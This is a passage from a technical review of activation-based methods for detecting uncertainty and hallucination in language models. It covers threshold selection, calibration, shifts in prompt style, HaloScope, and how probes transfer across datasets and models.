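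Dividing each activation by its length removes these differences, along with any information the length carries about uncertainty. A researcher can compare both versions on validation prompts. *D-Score* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements in a model's output), counts the singular values of a text's activation matrix that are large relative to the largest one. Rescaling the whole matrix doesn't change this count. However, the count measures how widely the activations spread, not their position along an uncertainty direction.

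### Choosing a threshold

The simplest threshold is the midpoint between the average scores of the two groups. In the example above, with certain prompts centred at 0 and uncertain ones at 2, the midpoint is 1. It flags 84% of uncertain prompts, but also 16% of certain ones, which are false alarms.

Another way to choose the threshold uses the ROC curve, which plots the share of uncertain prompts flagged against the share of certain prompts flagged at every possible threshold. The AUC is the area under this curve. A common choice is the threshold that maximizes Youden's J, the first share minus the second. Here that threshold is also 1. If uncertain scores had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, it would move to 1.24 while the midpoint stayed at 1.

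Neither rule accounts for how common uncertain prompts are. If 100 of every 1,000 prompts are uncertain, the midpoint threshold flags 84 of them and 143 of the 900 certain prompts, so only 37% of the flagged prompts are uncertain. That figure would be 84% on a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, which is how researchers usually build contrast sets.

A cost-based threshold takes the proportions into account. Let $p$ be the share of uncertain prompts, $C_m$ the cost of missing one and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. In the example, the odds that a prompt with score $x$ is uncertain are

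$$\frac{P(\text{uncertain}\mid x)}{P(\text{certain}\mid x)} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{2x-2}$$

Flagging the prompt is the cheaper choice when these odds exceed $C_f/C_m$, which gives the threshold

$$t = 1+\frac12\ln\frac{(1-p)\,C_f}{p\,C_m}$$

If 10% of prompts are uncertain and both kinds of error are equally bad, $t$ is 1 + ½ ln 9, or 2.10. A third option is to choose a false-alarm rate, say 5%, and use the threshold that produces it. The table compares the results when 10% of prompts are uncertain.

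| Rule | Threshold | Uncertain prompts caught | Certain prompts flagged | Alarms that are right | Errors per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint or Youden's J | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 37% | 159 |
| False-alarm rate of 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 5% | 59% | 81 |
| Equal costs | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 74% | 70 |

A system that never flagged anything would make 100 errors per 1,000 prompts, fewer than the midpoint rule. The midpoint is still the best choice if missing an uncertain prompt is nine times as bad as a false alarm. That weighting might be reasonable when an alarm only triggers a quick search, but not when it makes the system refuse to answer.

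The share of uncertain prompts can vary widely between uses. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detection, reports hallucinations in 2.5% of answers to commonsense questions and 93% of answers to scientific ones. A cost-based threshold suited to one domain would work very poorly in the other.

### How many prompts a threshold needs

Rates measured on small test sets are imprecise. If a threshold flags 84% of 40 uncertain prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.84\times0.16/40} = 0.058$, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 95%.

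Low false-alarm rates are even harder to establish. If the true rate is 5%, there is a 13% chance that 40 certain prompts will produce no false alarms. If a researcher sets the threshold at the highest score among $n$ certain prompts, the chance that the threshold's true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% is $0.95^n$, which drops below 5% only when $n$ reaches 59. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of activation monitors for AI agents, uses the same minimum of 59 cases for a 5% false-alarm rate, and 29 for 10%. One of its datasets had only 23 suitable cases, too few for either rate.

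Conformal prediction offers a weaker guarantee that requires fewer prompts and doesn't assume normal distributions. The researcher collects the scores of $n$ certain prompts and computes, for a new prompt with score $x$,

$$q(x) = \frac{1+\text{number of the } n \text{ scores that are at least } x}{n+1}$$

The system flags the prompt if $q(x)$ is at most 0.05. If a new prompt that the model is certain about comes from the same source as the other $n$ such prompts, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This works with $n$ as small as 19.

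The guarantee holds on average over the sets of certain prompts the researcher might have collected. With 40 prompts, the average false-alarm rate is 4.9%, but one set in twenty gives a threshold whose actual false-alarm rate is above 11%. The guarantee also doesn't cover the share of uncertain prompts the threshold catches, which could be close to zero if the score is poor.

### From scores to probabilities

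A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the prompts with a score of 0.8 should be uncertain. A high AUC doesn't imply calibration, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A classifier that gives 0.51 to every uncertain prompt and 0.50 to every certain one has an AUC of 1 but is poorly calibrated.

To get calibrated probabilities, the researcher estimates the function $m(x) = P(\text{uncertain}\mid x)$, which *proxymate* (2026) calls the calibration function, from labelled prompts that played no part in finding the direction. Two methods are common:

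- Platt scaling assumes that $m(x) = \sigma(ax+b)$ and fits the two numbers $a$ and $b$.
- Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the prompts by score and merges neighbours that are out of order. If the labels of six prompts, sorted by score, are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) also describes beta calibration, which generalises Platt scaling and can fit three parameters. Methods that can fit more shapes need more data.

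Platt scaling is exactly right for the normal distributions in the example, where

$$m(x) = \sigma\Big(2x-2+\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

Because of the last term, probabilities from a balanced contrast set are misleading when the share of uncertain prompts is different. A prompt with a score of 2 has an 88% chance of being uncertain if half of all prompts are uncertain, but only a 45% chance if 10% are. If the researcher knows the new share and the two score distributions haven't changed, they can correct the probabilities by adjusting only $b$.

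Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found that raw probe outputs can be poorly calibrated. They gave four models with two to eight billion parameters medical questions, each with a proposed answer, and trained linear probes on the activations to predict whether the answer was correct. To measure calibration error, they sorted predictions into ten bins and averaged the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency. Across 16 combinations of model and writing style, the average error was 0.341. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135 and isotonic regression to 0.234; they suspect that isotonic regression overfitted the small calibration sets. An error below 0.05 usually counts as well calibrated, and only one of the 16 combinations reached that level after Platt scaling.

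Calibration also can't fix a wrong ranking. For one question about p-values, the probe on Llama-3-8B assigned a 1.000 probability of being correct to the wrong answer and 0.003 to the right one. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme but still in the wrong order.

### When the style of the prompts changes

Suppose users start writing in a new style that raises every score in the example by 1. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.92. But a threshold of 1 now flags 50% of certain prompts instead of 16%, and the threshold chosen for a 5% false alarm rate now gives 26%. If the new style lowered every score by 1, the threshold of 1 would catch only half of the uncertain prompts.

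Mishra and colleagues tested this with real changes of style. They trained the probe on textbook-style questions and answers and applied it to the same kind of material rewritten in the language of patients, clinical notes and informal internet posts. The results for Llama-3-8B are below. The best cut-off maximises Youden's J on the test set itself, so the last column is optimistic.

| Style | AUC | Best cut-off | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at best cut-off |
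|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.808 | 0.64 | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Patient | 0.730 | 0.97 | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.681 | 1.00 | 59.5% | 65.0% |
| Informal | 0.699 | 0.04 | 63.0% | 68.0% |

The best threshold ranges from 0.04 to 1.00. Part of this variation may be noise, because each value comes from only 200 texts and many of the probe's outputs are close to 0 or 1. Choosing a better threshold recovers only part of the lost accuracy. Even with the best threshold, accuracy on the three new styles is 8.5 to 11.5 points lower than on textbook prose, because the probe ranks texts in those styles less well.

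Thresholds for other kinds of probe have similar problems. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a threshold for a memorisation probe so that it would flag 10% of positions in general text. It did so on new text from the same source, but it flagged 3.8% of positions in answers full of numbers and 12.7% in chat instructions. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a threshold intended to give a false alarm rate of at most 10% gave 18.67% (14 out of 75) on one test set. According to the study, a rate at least that high would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. Conformal prediction also assumes that they do, so it wouldn't have prevented this.

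A threshold can also stop working as intended when the model is updated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested probes that flag prompts, keeping each probe and its threshold fixed while the model received harmless updates. The false-alarm rate shifted while the AUC changed little, so checking the AUC after an update missed most of the failures. Estimating the false-alarm rate directly on a trusted set of harmless prompts detected most of them, and resetting the threshold on such prompts brought the rate back to its target. According to the paper, using live traffic for this is risky because the mix of prompts can drift and an attacker can influence it. For an uncertainty score, the equivalent of the trusted set would be a stored set of prompts that should score as certain, in each style that users are likely to write.

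### HaloScope

An influential earlier method combined a subspace score, a threshold and a trained classifier. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, wanted to detect hallucinated answers without labelling a large training set. Their method concerns the truth of an answer, not whether a prompt is uncertain, and it uses the activation at the last token of the question and answer together. It has four steps:

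1. Collect $N$ answers from the model without checking them, save an activation for each and subtract the average to get $f_i$.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition and give each answer a membership score:

$$\zeta_i = \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j\,(f_i^\top v_j)^2$$

3. Label an answer hallucinated if its score exceeds a threshold $T$, and truthful otherwise.
4. Train a small neural network to predict these labels from the activations, and use its output as the final score.

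Here $v_j$ is the $j$-th component and $s_j$ is its singular value. The paper prints the summation index as $i$, but it must be $j$ because the sum runs over components. The score is a weighted version of the squared length in the subspace, so it discards signs. It also favours high-variance components by more than the weight $s_j$ alone, because the squared coordinate on component $j$ averages $s_j^2/N$, which makes the component's average contribution $s_j^3/N$. Doubling the singular value therefore multiplies the average contribution by eight. In the earlier three-axis example, topic would account for 85% of the average score.

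Du and colleagues justify squaring the coordinates by suggesting that hallucinated answers may lie farther from the centre than truthful ones. This might hold when hallucinated answers are a small or moderate minority, but it can fail when they are more common. In the example with a gap of 2, the squared projection has an AUC of 0.81 if 10% of answers are hallucinated and 0.5 if 50% are. At 90%, the AUC is 0.19 because the truthful answers are the outliers.

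On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7b-chat, HaloScope reached an AUC of 0.786, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on true labels and 0.622 for semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. HaloScope still needed some labels, because Du and colleagues used 100 labelled answers to choose the layer, $k$ and $T$. The results are also noisy, since the AUC was 0.755 with 500 unlabelled answers and 0.786 with 512. That difference of 0.031 is larger than both HaloScope's gap of 0.024 to the supervised classifier and its advantage of 0.014 over a version without the singular-value weights, so both are too small to interpret.

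The neural network did better than the membership score alone on all four question sets, possibly because it takes the whole activation as input, including the signs that the membership score discards. In a test of transfer between datasets, only the subspace was transferred. The method reached an AUC of 0.763 on TruthfulQA with a subspace from TriviaQA and a network trained on TruthfulQA answers. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method still works less well when the unlabelled data differ drastically from the test data.

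Later detectors have mostly replaced the membership score with learned scores. *HARP* (2025) projects the activation of every token onto a "reasoning subspace", scores each projection with a trained network and keeps the highest score, so one wrong word can be enough to flag an answer. In its example, "Shanghai" scores 0.73 when given as the capital of the United States, while every token of the correct answer scores below 0.01. *FLaG* (2026) treats hallucinations as a mixture of failure types and learns to group them, instead of looking for a single subspace.

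Later work also uses the name HaloScope for different procedures. *SpanUQ* (2026) uses it for PCA followed by logistic regression on about 17,000 training sequences, with activations averaged over tokens. The average AUC of 0.820 that *SpanUQ* reports for HaloScope is therefore not a result for the original method.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors under the same protocol, also with activations averaged over the answer's tokens. Its adaptation of HaloScope averaged an AUC of 0.606 on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity, which uses only the probabilities of the generated tokens, averaged 0.760, and SAPLMA, a classifier trained on labelled answers, averaged 0.810. With the other three models, HaloScope scored between 0.566 and 0.609, below both alternatives each time. The change of token position may have lowered its scores, but these results give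 little reason to expect HaloScope to nearly match supervised training elsewhere, as it did on TruthfulQA.

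## How well the scores separate prompts, old and new

Inna Alieksieienko, an independent researcher, named PCA-based subspace analysis in preprints that have not been peer reviewed. Alieksieienko reports that the scores separate uncertain from certain prompts well, and almost perfectly in one model. Larger studies that use the mean difference instead of PCA better show how far such scores can be trusted, especially on questions unlike those used to find the direction.

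### What the PCA preprints report

*Epistemic Uncertainty Has a Geometric Address* covers ten models from seven organisations. Alieksieienko projected the activation at the last prompt token onto an uncertainty subspace and compared the scores of uncertain and certain prompts. The difference was significant in every model (p < 0.05) and in most of them p was below 0.001. The abstract mentions two control conditions, one for vocabulary and one for topic, but gives no AUCs.

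A p-value depends on the number of prompts as well as on the separation. With 40 prompts of each kind, a standard rank test gives p = 0.001 at an AUC of about 0.71. With 1,000 of each, it gives the same p-value at an AUC of 0.54. The p-values are therefore evidence that the scores differ in all ten models, but not that they differ by much.

*Epistemic State Space Classifier in Large Language Models* classifies prompts as certain, uncertain, hallucinating or refusing. Alieksieienko built each subspace from 40 contrasting pairs of activations at layer 21 and kept five components. A new prompt gets one score each for uncertainty, refusal and hallucination, and a logistic regression picks the class from these three scores. Alieksieienko tested the classifier with leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits it on all items but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for every item. The last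 column of the table is reconstructed from the reported percentages.

| Model | Reported accuracy | Correct out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.2% | 77 |
| Mistral-7B, versions 0.2 and 0.3 | 95.0% each | 76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.8% | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.0% | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.0% | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.8% | 71 |
| Falcon-7B | 86.2% | 69 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 81.2% | 65 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 70.0% | 56 |

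*Streaming Epistemic Geometry in Large Language Models* tracks the projection scores token by token as five models write their answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier using only the score at the first generated token had a leave-one-out AUC of 0.991. This is the highest figure in the three preprints, but it comes from one model, at a position just after the prompt instead of at its end. By then the model has already chosen its first word, and a word such as "Unfortunately" can reveal a refusal to anyone who reads it. The abstract reports that the classifier transfers to TruthfulQA without retraining, but gives no figure.

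### Eighty test items and an unknown chance level

The test set almost certainly had 80 items, or a multiple of 80, because every accuracy in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 80. The rounding also fits this explanation. Python, which the preprint's code uses, rounds an exact tie to the even digit, so 96.25 becomes 96.2 and 93.75 becomes 93.8.

The abstract doesn't state how the 80 items divide among the classes, so it's unclear what an accuracy of 70% should be compared with. If there were 20 prompts from each of the four classes, chance was 25%. If the items were the activations from 40 pairs, and the test was to tell the two halves of each pair apart, chance was 50%. All ten models scored above chance either way, but Phi-3.5-mini's result would be respectable in the first case and weak in the second.

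The results are also imprecise because there are only 80 prompts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 99% for Gemma-2-9B and from 59% to 79% for Phi-3.5-mini. The results for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B differ by only five prompts, so the order of the better models means little.

It isn't clear how the three scores use the five components, either. Alieksieienko says classifying a prompt takes three dot products, but projecting onto three subspaces of five components each takes fifteen. If each score is a single dot product, the classifier uses only three directions and none of the other components.

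### Leakage, layers and a cosine

Alieksieienko writes that the nested cross-validation in the classifier study corrects a data leak in earlier preprints. The abstract doesn't identify those preprints or the size of the error. The ten-model study came out before the correction, as did *Refusal Geometry in LLMs* (2026), which reports an AUC of 0.969 for recognising refusals on 30 held-out pairs. Neither result is strong evidence until someone repeats these analyses without the leak.

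With so few prompts, reusing prompts from the fit in the test can produce a separation even when the data contain no signal. Suppose the 40 uncertain activations are pure noise, as in the earlier example with 4,096 entries and a variance of 1 in each. Their average squared score along their first component is then about 120, while the average for activations not used in the fit is 1. If the same 40 prompts appear in the test, a score based on length separates these uncertain prompts perfectly from certain prompts that were not used in the fit.

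The preprints also differ on the depth at which the signal is strongest. In the ten-model study, it peaked at about 62% of the model's depth in most models and at about 86% in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. The classifier study reports layer 21 ("~62% depth") as the best layer in every model. But layer 21 is at 66% of the depth in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and at 81% in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26. For Gemma-2-2B, layer 21 is close to the peak found in the ten-model study, which would be around layer 22.

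*Hidden State Geometry Predicts Hallucination Before Generation* (Blashchuk, 2026), a later preprint from the same research series, reports a different best layer. Its linear probe for hallucination improved steadily from an AUC of 0.628 at layer 0 to 0.757 at layer 26 of 32. The model has done hardly any processing at layer 0, yet the probe there already has half of the best layer's advantage over guessing. This suggests that much of the separation comes from surface features of the questions.

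In the classifier study, Alieksieienko reports a cosine of −0.079 between a PCA vector and the mean difference, and takes it as confirmation that PCA found an independent direction related to the model's knowledge. But centring alone could produce the same cosine, as the algebra of pair differences showed. A cosine near zero is also weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. A direction that tracked prompt length or punctuation would probably be nearly orthogonal to the mean difference too. Only the direction's own AUC, on prompts not used in the PCA, could show that it is related to uncertainty.

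### Separation on questions of the same kind

Lavi and colleagues tested unanswerability directions on a larger scale. Their prompts told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer. From each of four question sets, they used 1,200 examples to find the direction, 800 for validation and 2,000 for the final test. Half the examples in each group were answerable. They computed the mean difference at every layer and several template tokens, then kept the candidate that most raised the probability of the reply "unanswerable" when added to the activations. The chosen directions came from layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B-IT.

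The table gives the AUC on the 800 examples and the F1 score on the test set. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that should have been flagged) and recall (the share of prompts that should have been flagged that were). The F1 scores here are averaged over both classes, and random guessing would get about 50%. The trained classifier is a logistic regression on activations, and the last column shows how well the model itself did by replying "unanswerable".

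| Model and question set | AUC | F1, direction | F1, trained classifier | F1, model's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.93 | 82.7% | 83.6% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3, RepLiQA | 0.99 | 96.4% | 98.1% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3, Natural Questions | 0.86 | 78.6% | 81.4% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3, MuSiQue | 0.91 | 77.1% | 83.0% | 69.6% |
| Gemma-3, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.93 | 84.2% | 85.9% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3, RepLiQA | 0.96 | 89.0% | 98.0% | 62.3% |
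| Gemma-3, Natural Questions | 0.87 | 80.6% | 83.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3, MuSiQue | 0.88 | 75.9% | 83.8% | 79.2% |

The directions separate the prompts well, though the trained classifier does better in all eight cases. Lavi and colleagues write that their method beats prompting, which is true for Llama-3 but not for Gemma-3 on Natural Questions or MuSiQue. The large gain on RepLiQA is still useful, because its passages cover material that isn't on the web and Gemma-3 identified only a third of the unanswerable questions there in its replies.

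They also tried adding the scores of two directions from different layers and token positions. After they reset the threshold for each question set, this raised the average F1 from 82.30% to 82.49%. The result gives no sign that a second direction would help much with this kind of unanswerability, though it isn't a test of a PCA subspace.

Predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly is harder. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) ran six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on open-ended questions and marked each answer right or wrong. They saved the activation at the last token of the question, before the model wrote anything, and subtracted the mean activation for questions answered wrongly from the mean for those answered correctly. A low score therefore corresponds to an uncertain prompt, although the labels are for correctness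 rather than uncertainty. They chose the layer using 10,000 TriviaQA questions and used the rest of their sample to find and test the direction.

On TriviaQA, the AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.83. The best layer varied by model, from layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B to layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Finding the direction took little data. Results were stable with 160 questions, and 2,560 questions worked as well as the full training set of 48,540.

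Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the direction with a classifier that received only an embedding of the question, a vector of 3,072 numbers from a separate OpenAI model. On TriviaQA this text classifier outperformed the direction in five of the six models, with an average AUC of 0.81 against 0.78. A more flexible version made of decision trees averaged 0.86 and outperformed the direction in all six. The comparison slightly favors the text classifiers, because a mean difference can't adjust its weights as a trained classifier can. Even so, the result agrees with Seo and colleagues' finding that when training and test questions are alike, the wording of a question reveals a lot about whether the model will get it right.

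The gap between AUCs near 0.9 for unanswerability and below 0.8 for correctness probably comes from the labels. A model can detect from the prompt alone that a passage lacks an answer, but whether it recalls a birth year correctly depends on facts it may have learned imperfectly, and partly on luck. Blashchuk reports AUCs of 0.652 to 0.757 for hallucination in seven models, including 0.740 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That is so far below the other preprint's 0.991 for a closely related model that the two must have used very different tasks. The lower figure is more consistent with *No Answer Needed*.

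### Questions of a new kind

The text classifier lost its lead when the questions changed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied the direction from TriviaQA, unchanged, to five other question sets. The table shows the AUC averaged over the six models, with the range for the direction in brackets. Stated confidence is the model's own estimate, from 0 to 100%, of its chance of being right.

| Questions | Direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
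|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 (0.73–0.83) | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Country in which a city lies | 0.84 (0.73–0.88) | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 (0.78–0.86) | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 (0.68–0.83) | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 (0.59–0.77) | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K, maths word problems | 0.56 (0.50–0.60) | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Excluding GSM8K, the direction was the best of the three methods in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and new question set. The text classifier did best on medals for Qwen 2.5 7B, and stated confidence did best on arithmetic for Llama 3.3 70B. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the model's chances of answering correctly that the text of the question lacks. The text classifier had learned which trivia topics a model is good at, and that knowledge didn't help with city names and was misleading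 on arithmetic.

Directions from narrower question sets did less well. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also computed a separate direction for each set, and most of these were nearly orthogonal to one another. The directions for cities and birth years were among the few that resembled each other and the TriviaQA direction. When a set has only one type of question, the mean difference can easily pick up something peculiar to that set, such as the region in which a city lies. TriviaQA covers so many topics that such peculiarities partly cancel.

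Cho and colleagues saw their probes for the correctness of supplied answers fail more sharply. They fitted a probe in a five-dimensional PLS subspace on TruthfulQA and tested it on science questions (SciQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and factual claims (FEVER). They then trained on three question sets together and tested on one they had left out.

| Model | Tested on TruthfulQA | New sets, trained on TruthfulQA only | New sets, joint training |
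|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.750 | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |

Training on TruthfulQA alone gave AUCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on new sets, even for models that had scored above 0.9 on TruthfulQA itself. Joint training raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models but hardly improved it in the three GPT-2 models. All the models below one billion parameters in this comparison had no instruction tuning, so it is unclear whether size or instruction tuning made the difference.

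Cho and colleagues attribute the failure to a difference in direction rather than a missing signal, because a probe trained on any one of the sets works on that set. On HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers, a probe trained on TruthfulQA had an AUC of only 0.18 to 0.47, while one trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The two probes' directions were almost orthogonal, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. Near-orthogonality can't fully explain the low scores, since an unrelated direction should have an AUC of about 0.5. An AUC of 0.18 means that wrong answers usually scored as more correct than right ones. Some other difference between right and wrong answers, perhaps in format or style, must be reversed between the two sets.

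Joint training may work well because its questions are varied, as with TriviaQA. But it also adds datasets that may resemble the test set more than TruthfulQA does. When SciQ is the test set, the training data include CommonsenseQA, which also has short questions with one right answer. Training on CommonsenseQA alone would show how much of the gain comes from that resemblance.

### Thresholds transfer worse than rankings

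A direction can still rank new questions well when its old threshold no longer works. For Ministral 8B, the TriviaQA direction had an AUC of 0.84 on questions about cities. If the scores are normally distributed, a well-placed threshold would give an accuracy of about 76%, but the threshold that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had chosen on TriviaQA gave 50%. For Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, the AUC was also 0.84, and the accuracy with the TriviaQA threshold was 52%.

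Lavi and colleagues had the same problem with unanswerable questions. They applied the direction and threshold they had found for Llama-3 on SQuAD 2.0 to MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The method labelled nearly every question unanswerable, so it caught 97.9% of the unanswerable questions but correctly classified only 16.4% of the answerable ones. When they kept the direction but chose a new threshold using labelled MuSiQue examples, both rates were about 77%.

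When a direction was taken from one set and tested on another, the new thresholds raised its average F1 over all twelve combinations from 69% to 82% for Llama-3 and from 73% to 79% for Gemma-3. The trained classifier averaged 66% for Llama-3 and 69% for Gemma-3. With new thresholds, the direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 11 of 12 cases for Llama-3 and 10 of 12 for Gemma-3, but the classifier kept its original threshold. When the direction also kept its original threshold, it beat the classifier in only 7 of 12 cases for each model.

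The directions found from passages also worked on questions without passages, but again only with new thresholds. On SelfAware, F1 was between 46% and 57% with the old thresholds and between 71% and 79% with new ones. On CREPE, a set of questions with false premises, F1 was at most 46% with the old thresholds and only 59–62% with new ones. A question with a false premise, such as one about the cause of an event that never happened, looks answerable. Detecting the false premise requires knowledge of the relevant fact, so directions found from missing passages may not help much.

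### Why word problems are different

None of the three methods in *No Answer Needed* could predict which problems a model would solve in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps. The direction's AUC stayed between 0.50 and 0.60, however many trivia questions Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used to find it. They conclude that recalling facts and reasoning about numbers may rely on different internal signals. The same direction did well on sums like 5 plus 2, so it doesn't fail on all mathematics.

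A simpler explanation is timing. A model can often retrieve a fact, or the result of an easy sum, by the time it has read the question, so its activation can already reflect success or failure. In a word problem, the mistake usually happens in steps that the model hasn't begun at the last prompt token, so the activation can contain only an impression of difficulty. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed the direction from GSM8K itself, they found a modest signal that the trivia direction misses, predicting success with 65% to 67% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

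The results may also depend on how the models answered. They solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems, a very low rate for such models, which suggests that they gave a final number without writing out their working. A model that reasons at length before answering has more chances to make mistakes and to correct them, and a score from the last prompt token can't reflect either.

### From one model to another

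Activations from different models don't share a coordinate system, so a researcher can't simply copy a direction from one model to another. One remedy is Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's on the same prompts. With this alignment, Alieksieienko's classifier was 55.6% accurate on a model other than the one it came from. If chance was 25%, the classifier kept some useful information after the transfer, but if chance was 50%, its accuracy was only one standard error above guessing for 80 items.

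Cho and colleagues had little success transferring correctness probes between models. A probe trained on GPT-2 reached an AUC of 0.59 on GPT-2 Medium, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2 Medium itself, and a probe transferred in the other direction reached 0.50. Between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B, which belong to different families, the AUC was 0.44 to 0.48. The preprints' description of the uncertainty signal as replicated across ten models can therefore only mean that the procedure works when repeated in each one. Every new model needs its own run of the contrast set, its own PCA and its own threshold.

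### Compared with the model's output

Whether activations beat the model's output depends heavily on the questions. Cho and colleagues compared their probes with token entropy, semantic entropy, and P(True), which is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether an answer is true. On TruthfulQA, these three measures had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.64 across four models, while the probes had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.94.

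The advantage of centroid distance over P(True) disappeared on ordinary questions. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, and the distance to the two centroids scored 0.91 to 0.97. TruthfulQA is unusual because it asks about popular misconceptions, which a model may assert with high probability, so Cho and colleagues claim an advantage only on misconception questions.

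Even there, the test puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage. In its original form, semantic entropy depends only on the question, so it would give a question's right and wrong answers the same value and could do no better than 0.5. A projection score taken at the end of the prompt would also fail, because the model hasn't yet processed either answer. The probe's success in this test is therefore evidence that it can recognise false answers, but very little evidence that it can recognise uncertain prompts.

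The studies that read the activation before the answer use weaker comparisons. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues include stated confidence but neither token probabilities nor repeated sampling. Lavi and colleagues count whether the model replied "unanswerable", but don't use the probability of that reply as a score with an adjustable threshold. Computing that probability would take the same single pass over the prompt as the projection, which makes it the most informative baseline still missing.

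*Streaming Epistemic Geometry in Large Language Models* compares its projection score with output entropy and reports that they catch different mistakes. The projection flagged errors in factual citations, while entropy flagged myths about physically improbable events. If this result holds on more than one small set of prompts, it makes sense to combine the two. The gains may be small, though, as they were when Liang and colleagues combined output measures with activations.

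## What the direction stands for

A score can separate uncertain prompts from certain ones without measuring uncertainty. To call the PCA subspace an uncertainty subspace, a researcher has to assume five things:

1. The model encodes uncertainty linearly, so moving along a straight line in activation space corresponds to more or less of it.
2. Uncertain and certain prompts differ mainly in their average activation.
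3. Nuisance variation doesn't swamp that difference.
4. One direction, or one small subspace, serves all kinds of uncertainty.
5. The direction doesn't track something that merely accompanies uncertainty, such as wrong answers, hard questions, refusals or hedged wording.

Nuisance variation can obscure the difference, depending on the contrast set and the matrix used for PCA. A matched test set can reveal when this happens. The other assumptions are about the model, and most of the evidence on them comes from studies that found their directions without PCA.

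### Straight lines and averages

If a model encoded uncertainty along a curve, a neural network trained on its activations should clearly outperform a linear probe. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) trained both for comparison with their own method. They used three models that write out their reasoning before answering, and 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks in trivia, academic subjects and olympiad mathematics. They labelled each final answer as correct or incorrect and took the activation at the marker that ends the reasoning. The results therefore concern correctness after reasoning, not uncertainty at the end of the prompt.

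Each classifier was trained on 256 labelled answers from one benchmark, and another 256 were used to choose its settings. The table gives the average AUC on new answers from the same benchmark, with the average on the other three benchmarks in brackets.

| Model | Mean difference | Linear probe | Network with three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.773 (0.731) | 0.810 (0.649) | 0.812 (0.619) |
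| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.722 (0.687) | 0.792 (0.659) | 0.789 (0.691) |
| Magistral Small | 0.700 (0.686) | 0.754 (0.616) | 0.754 (0.644) |

The network's score never differed from the linear probe's by more than 0.003 on the same benchmark, so there is no sign of a nonlinear pattern, although 256 examples may be too few to learn one. The mean difference scored 0.037 to 0.070 below the linear probe on that benchmark because it uses only the class averages. But it scored higher than the linear probe on the other benchmarks in all three models, so much of what the probe had learned beyond the averages was specific to one benchmark. This agrees with Cho and colleagues' finding that two class averages classify answers about as well as a trained classifier.

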